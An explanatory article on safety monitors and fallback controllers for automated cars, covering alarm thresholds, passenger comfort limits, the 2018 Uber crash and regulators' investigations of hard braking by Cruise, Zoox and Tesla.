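The car also keeps moving during the delay. At 15 m/s, it travels 7.5 metres in half a second. If an object is 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in time by braking immediately at 5.6 m/s². After the delay, it has 12.5 metres left and must brake at 9 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

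Stocco and Calzana compare the average of the last few scores with the threshold, so a single bad frame has little effect. Ward and colleagues' 50-step filter gives the newest scores the most weight, which somewhat shortens the delay caused by averaging, but 50 steps would still span five seconds in a car with 10 frames a second.

The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, makes the delay depend on the size of the score:

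$$
S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - d), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > \lambda .
$$

Each frame adds its score $s_t$ minus an allowance $d$ to the running total. With an allowance of 0.05 and a limit $\lambda$ of 0.1, a score of 0.07 has to last six frames to raise an alarm, while a score of 0.2 raises one immediately. An extreme change therefore raises an alarm sooner than a doubtful one. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that the allowance and the limit vary between environments and need tuning, which again requires some idea of what the novelties will look like.

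### One threshold for caution and another for takeover

With a single threshold, every alarm triggers the same response, so the threshold must be high enough to make hard interventions rare. A car can instead begin to slow gently at a low threshold and hand over to the safety controller only at a high one.

The cost formula supports this. Gentle slowing prevents less harm than a takeover, but it also does far less harm when the alarm is false. If slowing prevents half as much harm as a takeover and its false alarms do a hundredth as much, it is worthwhile at one fiftieth of the likelihood ratio that justifies a takeover.

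Suppose the lower threshold flags 1 harmless frame in 1,000, and each flagged frame makes the car slow at 1 m/s² for one second and then speed up again at the same rate. If the car was travelling at 15 m/s, each false alarm delays it by one metre, or 0.07 seconds. At 10 frames per second, there would be 36 false alarms in an hour of driving, for a total delay of 2.4 seconds. If each one triggered a takeover with full braking instead, the car would be impossible to sell.

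Two thresholds also reduce the harm from a persistence rule, since the car can slow while it waits for the takeover condition to persist. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during the half-second wait in the earlier example, it slows to 13.5 m/s with 12.9 metres left. It must then brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop in time, instead of 9 m/s², so an ordinary car can still avoid the object.

Two thresholds help less when the novelty score jumps past both at once and the takeover has no delay, because the car has no time to respond gently. They also don't help when a dangerous scene scores below both. The lower threshold must be high enough that the car isn't always slowing.

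Sinha and colleagues describe a similar choice about how large a perception error the system should tolerate. A system that tolerates large errors rarely needs the fallback but must always leave more room, while one that tolerates only small errors can drive less cautiously but falls back more often. A lower threshold for caution lets the system leave the extra room only when perception seems less reliable.

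### Detection scores and driving results

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its curve, which is the chance that a random dangerous window scores higher than a random harmless one. This area is a poor guide to how the detector performs at any particular threshold. In Stocco and Calzana's tests, a variational autoencoder and a network that predicts each image from earlier ones both reached 0.92, but with the threshold at $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the autoencoder caught 56% of the dangerous windows and the predictive network caught 3.5%. A convolutional autoencoder reached 0.86 and caught none at that threshold.

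Stocco and Calzana also scored recorded images, so an alarm never changed what the car did. An alarm in a moving car slows it down, which changes the next images and gives the policy more time. The alarm may also make the car brake unnecessarily, and a recording cannot show the consequences. A detector that catches 70% of failures early may prevent more collisions than one that catches 95% too late for the safety controller to act.

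Hoque and colleagues measured what happened when alarms led to interventions. They tested each version of the trained robot in 20 trials of the ring task. With both the novelty and risk thresholds, the robot averaged 1.35 calls for help per successful run and succeeded in all 20 trials. Without the novelty threshold, it averaged only 0.33 calls but succeeded in 12 trials. Without the risk threshold, it averaged 1.39 calls and succeeded in 18. An older method averaged four calls per run and succeeded in 17, so more alarms did not mean better results.

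Sinha and colleagues likewise tested the detector and the fallback as one system. In their simulation, a vision network trained on clear mornings guided an aircraft taxiing down a runway. When it began to rain, the network's errors grew at once, and without a monitor the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. With the calibrated monitor and a fallback that did not depend on the network, the system met its safety target with few false alarms. Calibrating the monitor took far fewer examples than retraining the network would have. The fallback mattered as much as the threshold, because the controller always kept the aircraft able to stop safely without vision.

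Hu and colleagues' small wheeled robot completed all 80 of its test runs, but success rates don't measure how an intervention feels. When a moving obstacle cut across the robot's path, the expert controller typically stopped abruptly. The robot avoided the obstacle either way, but it needed several rounds of further training to learn to steer behind the obstacle without the sudden stop.

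## What passengers feel, and what limiting harsh braking can cost

Passengers feel an intervention as a change in the car's motion. Engineers measure deceleration and jerk when the car brakes, and in bends they also measure lateral acceleration, which is the speed squared divided by the bend's radius. In a bend with a 50-metre radius, lateral acceleration is 2 m/s² at 10 m/s and 4.5 m/s² at 15 m/s. At the higher speed, passengers have to hold themselves upright.

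Motion sickness builds up over minutes, so it can't be predicted from a single peak value. Accelerations that repeat every two to ten seconds, as in stop-and-go traffic, cause it most easily. One emergency stop is unlikely to make anyone sick. But a safety filter that intervenes early and gently might make passengers sick if it slows the car every few seconds and then lets it speed up again, even if they hardly notice each correction.

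### Comfort limits and the experiments behind them

Published limits vary a great deal. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reviews several, including those in ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control. Others come from Hoberock's survey of public transport (1976), Förstberg's study of Swedish trains (2000) and recordings of ordinary driving by Feng and colleagues (2017).

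| Limit | Acceleration or braking | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 22179, maximum automatic braking, depending on speed | 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 2.5 to 5 m/s³ |
| Hoberock, probably acceptable in public transport | 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² | up to 2.94 m/s³ |
| Förstberg, sideways motion that 20% of passengers find uncomfortable | 0.84 m/s² | 0.42 m/s³ |
| Förstberg, sideways motion that 50% find uncomfortable | 1.18 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ |
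| Feng and colleagues, 99th percentile in ordinary driving | 2.85 m/s² | 2.6 m/s³ |

The standard gives no empirical grounds for its values. The public transport limits are lower partly because passengers who are standing or walking tolerate less than seated ones.

Förstberg's two thresholds also indicate how much passengers differ. One in five is uncomfortable at 0.84 m/s², and an increase of only 0.34 m/s² raises that to one in two.

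The jerk figures are harder to compare because they depend on how the researchers smoothed their measurements. Feng and colleagues averaged acceleration over one second before calculating jerk. A jerk of 32 m/s³ that lasts a quarter of a second comes out as 8 m/s³ after one-second averaging. This averaging may have removed uncomfortable jolts from the older data.

For their own experiment, de Winkel and colleagues put 23 people in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pulses of motion forwards, backwards and to either side, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and jerk of up to 15 m/s³. They rated each pulse against an average one set at 100. Afterwards they matched their numbers to words from "excellent" to "terrible", so that the researchers could compare people who used the scale differently.

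Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, by an amount that depended on the direction. Participants found pulses with higher jerk more comfortable, although most comfort limits are based on the opposite assumption. This is probably because a pulse with higher jerk is shorter if the peak stays the same. A smooth pulse that peaks at 2 m/s² lasts 1.6 seconds with a jerk of 8 m/s³, but 0.8 seconds with 15 m/s³.

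The result suggests that a jerk limit alone is a poor measure of comfort, and that designers should pay at least as much attention to how hard and how long the car brakes. It does not mean that a sudden jump to 8 m/s² is comfortable, because when a safety controller brakes hard, several seconds of strong deceleration follow the jolt. Researchers are still developing a common way to measure braking comfort. Guo, Kedia and colleagues (2026) propose a standard test plan in *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*.

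### Discomfort, surprise and injury

The Delft participants rated discomfort, meaning how unpleasant a motion felt, and a beep warned them before each pulse. In a car, surprise matters too. Passengers barely notice braking at 2 m/s² before a red light, but on an empty road the same braking makes them look up to see what is wrong. According to ISO 2631, a standard on vibration and shock, a motion may be unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another.

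Injury is a separate harm, though surprise makes it more likely because people who don't expect the braking can't brace for it. Comfort experiments are of little help for assessing injury risk because full braking, at 8 m/s², is four times as strong as the strongest pulse in the Delft simulator.

Certain US employers must report work-related injuries to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, which publishes the individual cases in its *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data*. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported that the cases from 2024 and 2025 included 16 injuries among test drivers who worked for Waymo through a contractor, and up to eight at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Most came from hard braking. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

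BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* cites 11 injuries that Transdev, the contractor, reported for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. In at least two other cases the cause was also unclear, so the car may have reacted to an obstacle that did not exist.

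Hard braking can also injure people even when it is justified. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a Waymo test driver who needed 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path. Another driver's hand got caught in a fast-turning steering wheel and bent until he heard a crack. That injury is specific to test drivers, who keep their hands near the wheel, but a robotaxi passenger could get whiplash just as easily.

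Zoox drivers reported repeated short, sharp braking, known as "brake jabs", sometimes for debris that was not there. In July 2026, drivers said that the modified Toyota Highlanders they tested were still braking too hard. In a "nogo", an internal fault shuts down the whole automated system and the car stops abruptly, even at high speed. Unlike a car that brakes for imaginary debris, a car in a nogo may really be unable to drive on, but that doesn't explain why it has to stop so hard if the road ahead was clear a moment earlier.

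Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and that it has driven tens of millions of miles with human operators on board. Zoox said it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet has driven. Both are right to mention mileage, but neither reply, as BGR reports it, gives the figure for 2024 and 2025, so we can't calculate an injury rate. The records also cover only employees, so we can't tell from them how often paying passengers get hurt.

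The records are also of limited use for choosing between a hard switch and a gentler intervention, because they rarely show whether the braking came from the learned policy, a safety controller, a system shutdown or even the test driver. OSHA's *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* also states that a recorded injury does not imply that the employer or employee was at fault. The cases are good evidence that harsh braking injures people in automated cars, but weak evidence that takeovers by safety controllers cause those injuries.

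### A policy that can only choose comfortable actions

One way to prevent harsh braking is to remove it from the actions available to the learned policy. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) do this in a driving simulator in *Comfort by Construction*. They noticed that policies trained by trial and error often avoid collisions with violent last-second manoeuvres, because the simulators allow them. A simulated car can go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second. The unrestricted policy exceeded even the limits of aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of its steps, and its worst jerk was about 46 times the limit.

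Their method recalculates the permitted actions at every step. For braking and accelerating in a straight line, the next acceleration must satisfy

$$
a - j_{\max}\Delta t \;\le\; a_{\text{next}} \;\le\; a + j_{\max}\Delta t, \qquad a_{\min} \le a_{\text{next}} \le a_{\max},
$$

where $a$ is the present acceleration, $j_{\max}$ the jerk limit and $\Delta t$ the length of a step, here 0.1 seconds. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a car that is not yet braking can reach at most 0.5 m/s² of braking in the next step. It needs 14 steps to reach 7 m/s².

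Steering is more complicated because lateral acceleration is roughly $v^2 \tan\delta / L$, where $v$ is the car's speed, $\delta$ is the angle of the front wheels and $L$ is the distance between the axles. If $L$ is 2.8 metres and the lateral limit is 2 m/s², the wheels may turn by 3.2 degrees at 10 m/s but by only 0.8 degrees at 20 m/s.

This causes a problem for a policy that chooses from a fixed list of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. At high speed, most of the steering commands are too strong. If the simulator cuts them back to the limit, many choices produce the same movement and the policy loses fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead spread all 91 choices over the range permitted at that moment. The middle choice repeats the previous action if the limits allow it.

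Each version was trained on 80,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested on 10,000 others. The aggressive limits match the extremes of human driving, and the normal limits match what seated passengers find comfortable.

| Version | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive limits, commands cut back | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
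| Aggressive limits, choices spread out | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal limits, commands cut back | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal limits, choices spread out | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The limits almost eliminated uncomfortable motion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the drawback small, since the aggressive limits reduced the share of cars reaching their goal by less than two percentage points. But collisions more than tripled under the aggressive limits and rose almost fivefold under the normal ones. Spreading out the choices helped only slightly, and under the normal limits it led to more collisions than cutting commands back did.

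Part of that increase is an artefact, because the unrestricted policy used manoeuvres that no real car could perform to avoid some collisions. It may have avoided others by braking harder than the aggressive limits allow but no harder than a real car can, since those limits are well within what tyres and brakes can do. Separating the two effects would require a version limited only by the physics of the car, which the comparison lacks. For a real car, the increase in collisions under the aggressive limits is therefore probably smaller than a tripling, but nobody knows by how much.

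An emergency might require more than the limit allows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues answer that the policy keeps the full range a human driver would use, and that a manufacturer can choose looser limits. This is reasonable for most traffic, but looser limits would apply even on trips where nothing goes wrong. To relax the limits only in an emergency, the car would have to recognise one, so it would again need a monitor and a threshold.

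### How Uber's test car suppressed its own braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how limits on braking and jerk contributed to the crash.

The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator behind the wheel. The system kept the car's movements smooth in ordinary driving. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then responded in two stages, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

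1. For one second the system suppressed its planned braking. It used the time to verify the hazard and look for another path, while the operator could take over. The operator got no alert at this point.
2. If the hazard was still there, the system checked whether braking within both limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

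Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms could have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern had some basis, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the preceding 18 months. But the rule weakened the car's response to the most dangerous hazards. The car could brake promptly for a hazard that required a deceleration of 6 m/s², but would not brake for a full second if the hazard required 8 m/s².

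The recorded data show how this played out.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | about 20 m/s | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | The system reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside its path |
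| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | An unknown object was partly in the lane, and the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second suppression began |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The suppression ended, the alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Before the suppression ended, the car slowed slightly for a planned right turn, not in response to her.

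The jerk limit mattered about as much as the one-second delay, which is the best-known part of the design. The car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began, and police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. The next table gives the car's estimated speed at the point of impact under different rules. The estimates ignore brake delay and assume that the car was already slowing at 1 m/s² for the turn.

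| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk at most 5 m/s³ | about 14 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk at most 20 m/s³ | about 10 m/s |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 8 m/s |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops just short |

If Uber had removed only the suppression and let the car brake within its two limits, the car would still have hit the woman at about 50 km/h. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the time left.

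The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. It began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. Slowing the car was often enough to avoid her because it gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed down substantially.

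Uber relied on the operator to make up for all this. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It considered that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is expected to make errors. But it objected to combining that suppression with a car that would not brake hard merely to reduce an impact and no longer had the factory system that might have braked in both cases.

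### Different limits for ordinary driving and for emergencies

In ordinary driving, a comfort limit lengthens the stopping distance. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at no more than 3 m/s², with a jerk of at most 2.5 m/s³, needs about 46 metres to stop, compared with 37.5 metres without the jerk limit. The learned policy can allow for the extra nine metres by braking earlier, which usually makes the trip slightly slower at worst.

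In an emergency the car has no distance to spare, so the same kind of limit raises the speed of the collision. With Uber's original limits, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 26 metres to stop, so it would hit a person standing 20 metres ahead at about 9 m/s. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ and the same maximum braking, it would stop in under 19 metres.

This is an argument for limiting how hard the learned policy can brake while letting the safety controller brake at full force. *Comfort by Construction* describes a method that would suit the policy, though a policy that can't brake hard will probably need the safety controller more often. The arrangement also depends on recognising emergencies correctly, and a false alarm would expose passengers to full braking.

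A car can reduce that risk by braking moderately while it checks. If Uber's car had braked at 3 m/s² during its one-second suppression, a false alarm would have slowed it from 19.3 to 16.3 m/s, which is unpleasant but within the range that ISO 22179 allows for cruise control. In the actual crash, moderate braking followed by full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 m/s. Full braking from the start might have avoided the impact, so even a second of checking can be too long when the hazard is this close.

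After the crash, Uber gradually removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The company reported no increase in false hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s), on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its tests provide little evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

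Uber also changed how the system tracked pedestrians and predicted their paths. In the company's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Steady braking at 2.6 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time.

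## How sudden interventions affect other road users

When a safety controller brakes hard, the driver behind sees only brake lights and a shrinking gap, and has to work out what is happening before reacting. Drivers do this well when they can predict what the car ahead will do. Sudden interventions make that difficult, especially when they have no visible cause on the road.

### Predictable and legible motion

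People tend to call a robot predictable whenever its movements make sense to them. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two properties and shows that they can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches the expectations of an observer who already knows the robot's goal, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as anyone would expect, but write more carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

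Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is going to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. The quickest comfortable way is to hold its speed until 37.5 metres before the crossing and then brake at 3 m/s². Someone who knows that the car will stop would expect roughly this. But the pedestrian doesn't know, and until the braking starts, the car looks like one that won't stop. If it starts braking at 50 metres instead, at 2.25 m/s², the pedestrian can tell 0.8 seconds sooner. The earlier braking is more legible but a little less predictable, because it takes longer than necessary.

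Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient motion. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and observers consider a path exponentially less likely as its cost rises. They then infer the goal $G$ from the motion so far, $m$, using Bayes' rule:

$$
P(G \mid m) \;\propto\; P(m \mid G)\, P(G).
$$

If a car holds its speed until a hard switch, the driver behind has no evidence that it is about to stop and still expects it to carry on when full braking begins. Gentle braking beforehand would provide that evidence. On an open road, the driver behind might initially put the chance that the car ahead is about to stop at 2%. If half of all cars about to stop brake gently in any given second, but only 2% of cars that will carry on do so, one second of gentle braking should raise the driver's estimate to 34%. A second one should raise it to 93%, if each second counts as independent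 evidence.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human moving towards one of two objects. Some saw a direct path and others a path that exaggerated the direction of the target. On a score that rewarded quick and correct guesses about the target, the exaggerated path got 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have got 2.5. The direct path matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five other people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to reach straight for the object, and another thought it would have to move one joint at a time.

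In another experiment, with 320 people, moderately exaggerating the robot's path made it more legible, but exaggerating it further brought no additional benefit. In a follow-up, people who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident, and more of them suspected that the robot was going for neither object. A car that crawls along an empty road long before a crossing could confuse people in the same way.

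These effects were mostly small, and a video of a reaching arm is very different from traffic. Still, the distinction transfers well. The result for HERB probably does too, because drivers who have rarely seen a robotaxi may differ in what they expect it to do.

### Why two controllers can look like two drivers

A driver who follows a car for a few minutes learns its style, including how much distance it keeps and how gently it slows for red lights. In Dragan and Srinivasa's terms, the follower has estimated the cost function that the car ahead minimises. If a learned policy is driving, that estimate describes the learned policy. The safety controller may have a very different objective, such as staying inside the recoverable set by braking as hard as possible. When it takes over, the follower's estimate suddenly stops predicting what the car will do.

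Human drivers also brake hard without warning when a child runs into the road, but the driver behind may see the child too, or at least notice people near the kerb and be ready. When a novelty alarm triggers the braking, the driver behind may have to respond to braking they can't explain, because the cause, such as a patch of low sun, may look harmless to them.

Returning to the learned policy can also mislead the driver behind, who relaxes when the brake lights go out and the car speeds up. If the safety controller takes over again a second later, that driver has already come closer. Rapid switching between the controllers makes the brake lights flicker, so the driver behind can hardly tell from them whether the car will stop. A stricter condition for returning to the learned policy, as in hysteresis, helps the traffic behind as well as the passengers.

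People can learn to predict how a machine moves, up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary results in which familiarity helped observers predict a robot arm's motion, but with severe limits when the motion was less natural. Drivers in a city with many robotaxis can learn how the cars ordinarily drive because they see it every day, but they hardly ever see a sudden switch to the safety controller. A controller that intervenes less often surprises other drivers less often, but each intervention is probably more surprising because they haven't had the chance to learn the pattern. This problem doesn't arise when the learned policy slows early to avoid a hazard, because other drivers see it do so every day.

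### The driver behind

Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 15 metres apart, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. When the front car brakes to a stop at a rate $a_{\text{front}}$, the rear car must brake at no less than

$$
a_{\text{rear}} = \frac{v^2}{2\left(\dfrac{v^2}{2a_{\text{front}}} + g - v\rho\right)},
$$

where $v$ is the speed of both cars, $g$ the gap and $\rho$ the reaction time. The bracket is the distance left for braking. It consists of the front car's braking distance plus the gap, minus the distance the rear car covers before its driver reacts. Here the driver covers 22.5 metres while reacting, which is 7.5 metres more than the gap. The rear car therefore has to stop in 7.5 metres less than the front car.

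If the front car brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in 56.3 metres. That leaves the rear car 48.8 metres to brake in, so braking at 2.3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14.1 metres and leaves the rear car only 6.6 metres.

| Braking of the front car | Braking the rear car needs |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
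| 5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² | 17 m/s² |

No ordinary car can brake at 17 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², its driver can avoid a collision as long as the front car brakes at no more than about 5.2 m/s². If the front car brakes fully, the rear car hits the stationary front car at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

The driver behind is too close. With a gap of 22.5 metres, or a reaction time of one second, the rear car would only have to brake as hard as the front car. Under RSS, the collision would be the rear driver's fault. But a robotaxi's designers know that people follow this closely, and the passengers in both cars get hurt regardless of fault.

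Braking in two stages greatly reduces how hard the driver behind has to brake. If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds and then at 8 m/s², the driver behind is already reacting when the hard braking starts and can avoid a collision by braking at 5.2 m/s². However, the front car travels 29 metres before it stops instead of 14, so its safety controller has to act about a second earlier. The driver behind also has to brake hard enough from the start, but ordinary brake lights show only that a car is braking, not how hard.

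How quickly a false alarm ends also matters. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed of 7 m/s, the driver behind has 7 metres left when they start to react and needs to brake at 4.6 m/s², which is unpleasant but possible. Ending a false alarm within a second can therefore prevent a collision that continued braking would have caused.

### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

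NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking by automated cars from several companies, including Cruise, Zoox and Tesla. The consequences of the braking differed greatly between these cases.

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), an investigation began in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. In each, a Cruise car braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind. All three Cruise cars had a human safety driver at the wheel.

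NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, counts 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's software. NHTSA selected them using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. The agency concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and caused injuries. That is one crash for every 763 hard-braking events. The risk from needless braking may be quite different, but nobody has published how many of the events were needless.

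Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024 at NHTSA's request, but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It had presented data to NHTSA showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that software updates had made such braking rarer still. It also linked eight collisions to the problem, not ten. The comparison with human drivers is a fair point, but the recall report includes neither rate. The cars could also have a low overall rate and still have the particular weakness around vehicles close behind that the report describes. The software sometimes mispredicted the path of a close follower, and the sensors were less precise at very short range. In other cases the car braked for a supposed risk ahead that was unrelated to the follower.

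Zoox describes two crashes in April 2024, both with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked too hard in response to a cyclist beside it, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

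Braking is a bad response to a danger from behind. Suppose a motorcycle is 10 metres back and closing at 5 m/s. If the car holds its speed, the rider has two seconds to brake or steer, and the worst outcome is an impact at 5 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the rider has 1.2 seconds, and a rider who doesn't react hits the car at 12 m/s. Even when a monitor correctly predicts such a collision, switching to a safety controller that can only brake can make it worse.

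In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA found that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of them causing injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025, after it had already updated them. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. It also reported that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024 or ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. With a fleet this small, a few months without a recurrence are encouraging but not conclusive.

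The Tesla investigation concerned driver assistance, where a human supervises the car. Owners had complained since late 2021 of what became known as phantom braking, in which their cars slowed suddenly for no reason while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or adaptive cruise control was on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and about 25,900 incidents. NHTSA identified no crashes. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

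Some of the incidents were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity had prompted some of the complaints, so the fall may partly reflect fading attention. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

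| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| Events counted | 7,632 hard-braking events | Number not published | About 25,900 incidents |
| Crashes the cars contributed to | 10 | 4 | None identified |
| Injuries | 4 | 3 | None identified |
| Outcome | Recall, August 2024 | Recall, March 2025 | Closed without action, June 2026 |

The event counts are not comparable because Cruise's come from a search of vehicle data, while Tesla's depend heavily on whether drivers complained. The difference in crashes is more informative and has several likely causes.

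The braking in the Tesla cases was usually moderate. Losing 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². But the extremes of the ranges give decelerations from 1.5 to 8.9 m/s², so some drivers may have experienced nearly full braking.

Traffic on a highway also tends to leave longer gaps. At 30 m/s, a vehicle following two seconds behind is 60 metres back. If the car ahead slows by 15 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres, even if the follower doesn't react. Cruise and Zoox were driving in cities, where cyclists and motorcyclists often ride a few metres behind a car and have no bodywork to protect them.

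Finally, Tesla's drivers could end the braking with the accelerator. A passenger in a driverless robotaxi can't. Safety drivers can, but their presence did not prevent the first three Cruise collisions or the two Zoox crashes in April 2024. A safety driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react is too late to help someone a few metres behind, and pressing the accelerator is dangerous if the obstacle turns out to be real. (Hard braking has also injured test drivers themselves.)

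None of the three files identifies a switch between controllers as the cause of the braking. NHTSA attributes the braking to the driving software as a whole, without recording whether a learned policy or a safety controller commanded it. Cruise changed its perception, prediction and planning software, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists the cause as "not reported". For Tesla, NHTSA states that the phantom braking was separate from automatic emergency braking, the part of the car most like a safety controller, so the main driving system produced it. To identify a switch, investigators would need to know which controller issued the command, what score the monitor had computed, and what the learned policy would have done. The cases are still good evidence of how sudden braking affects the traffic behind, since a motorcyclist faces the same problem whichever controller caused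 it.

### How often other drivers hit robotaxis from behind

Investigations concentrate on failures. To assess the overall record, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. The data cover about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024.

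Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, but human drivers don't report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each automated-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the 159 of 736 crashes that met this test, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

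| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
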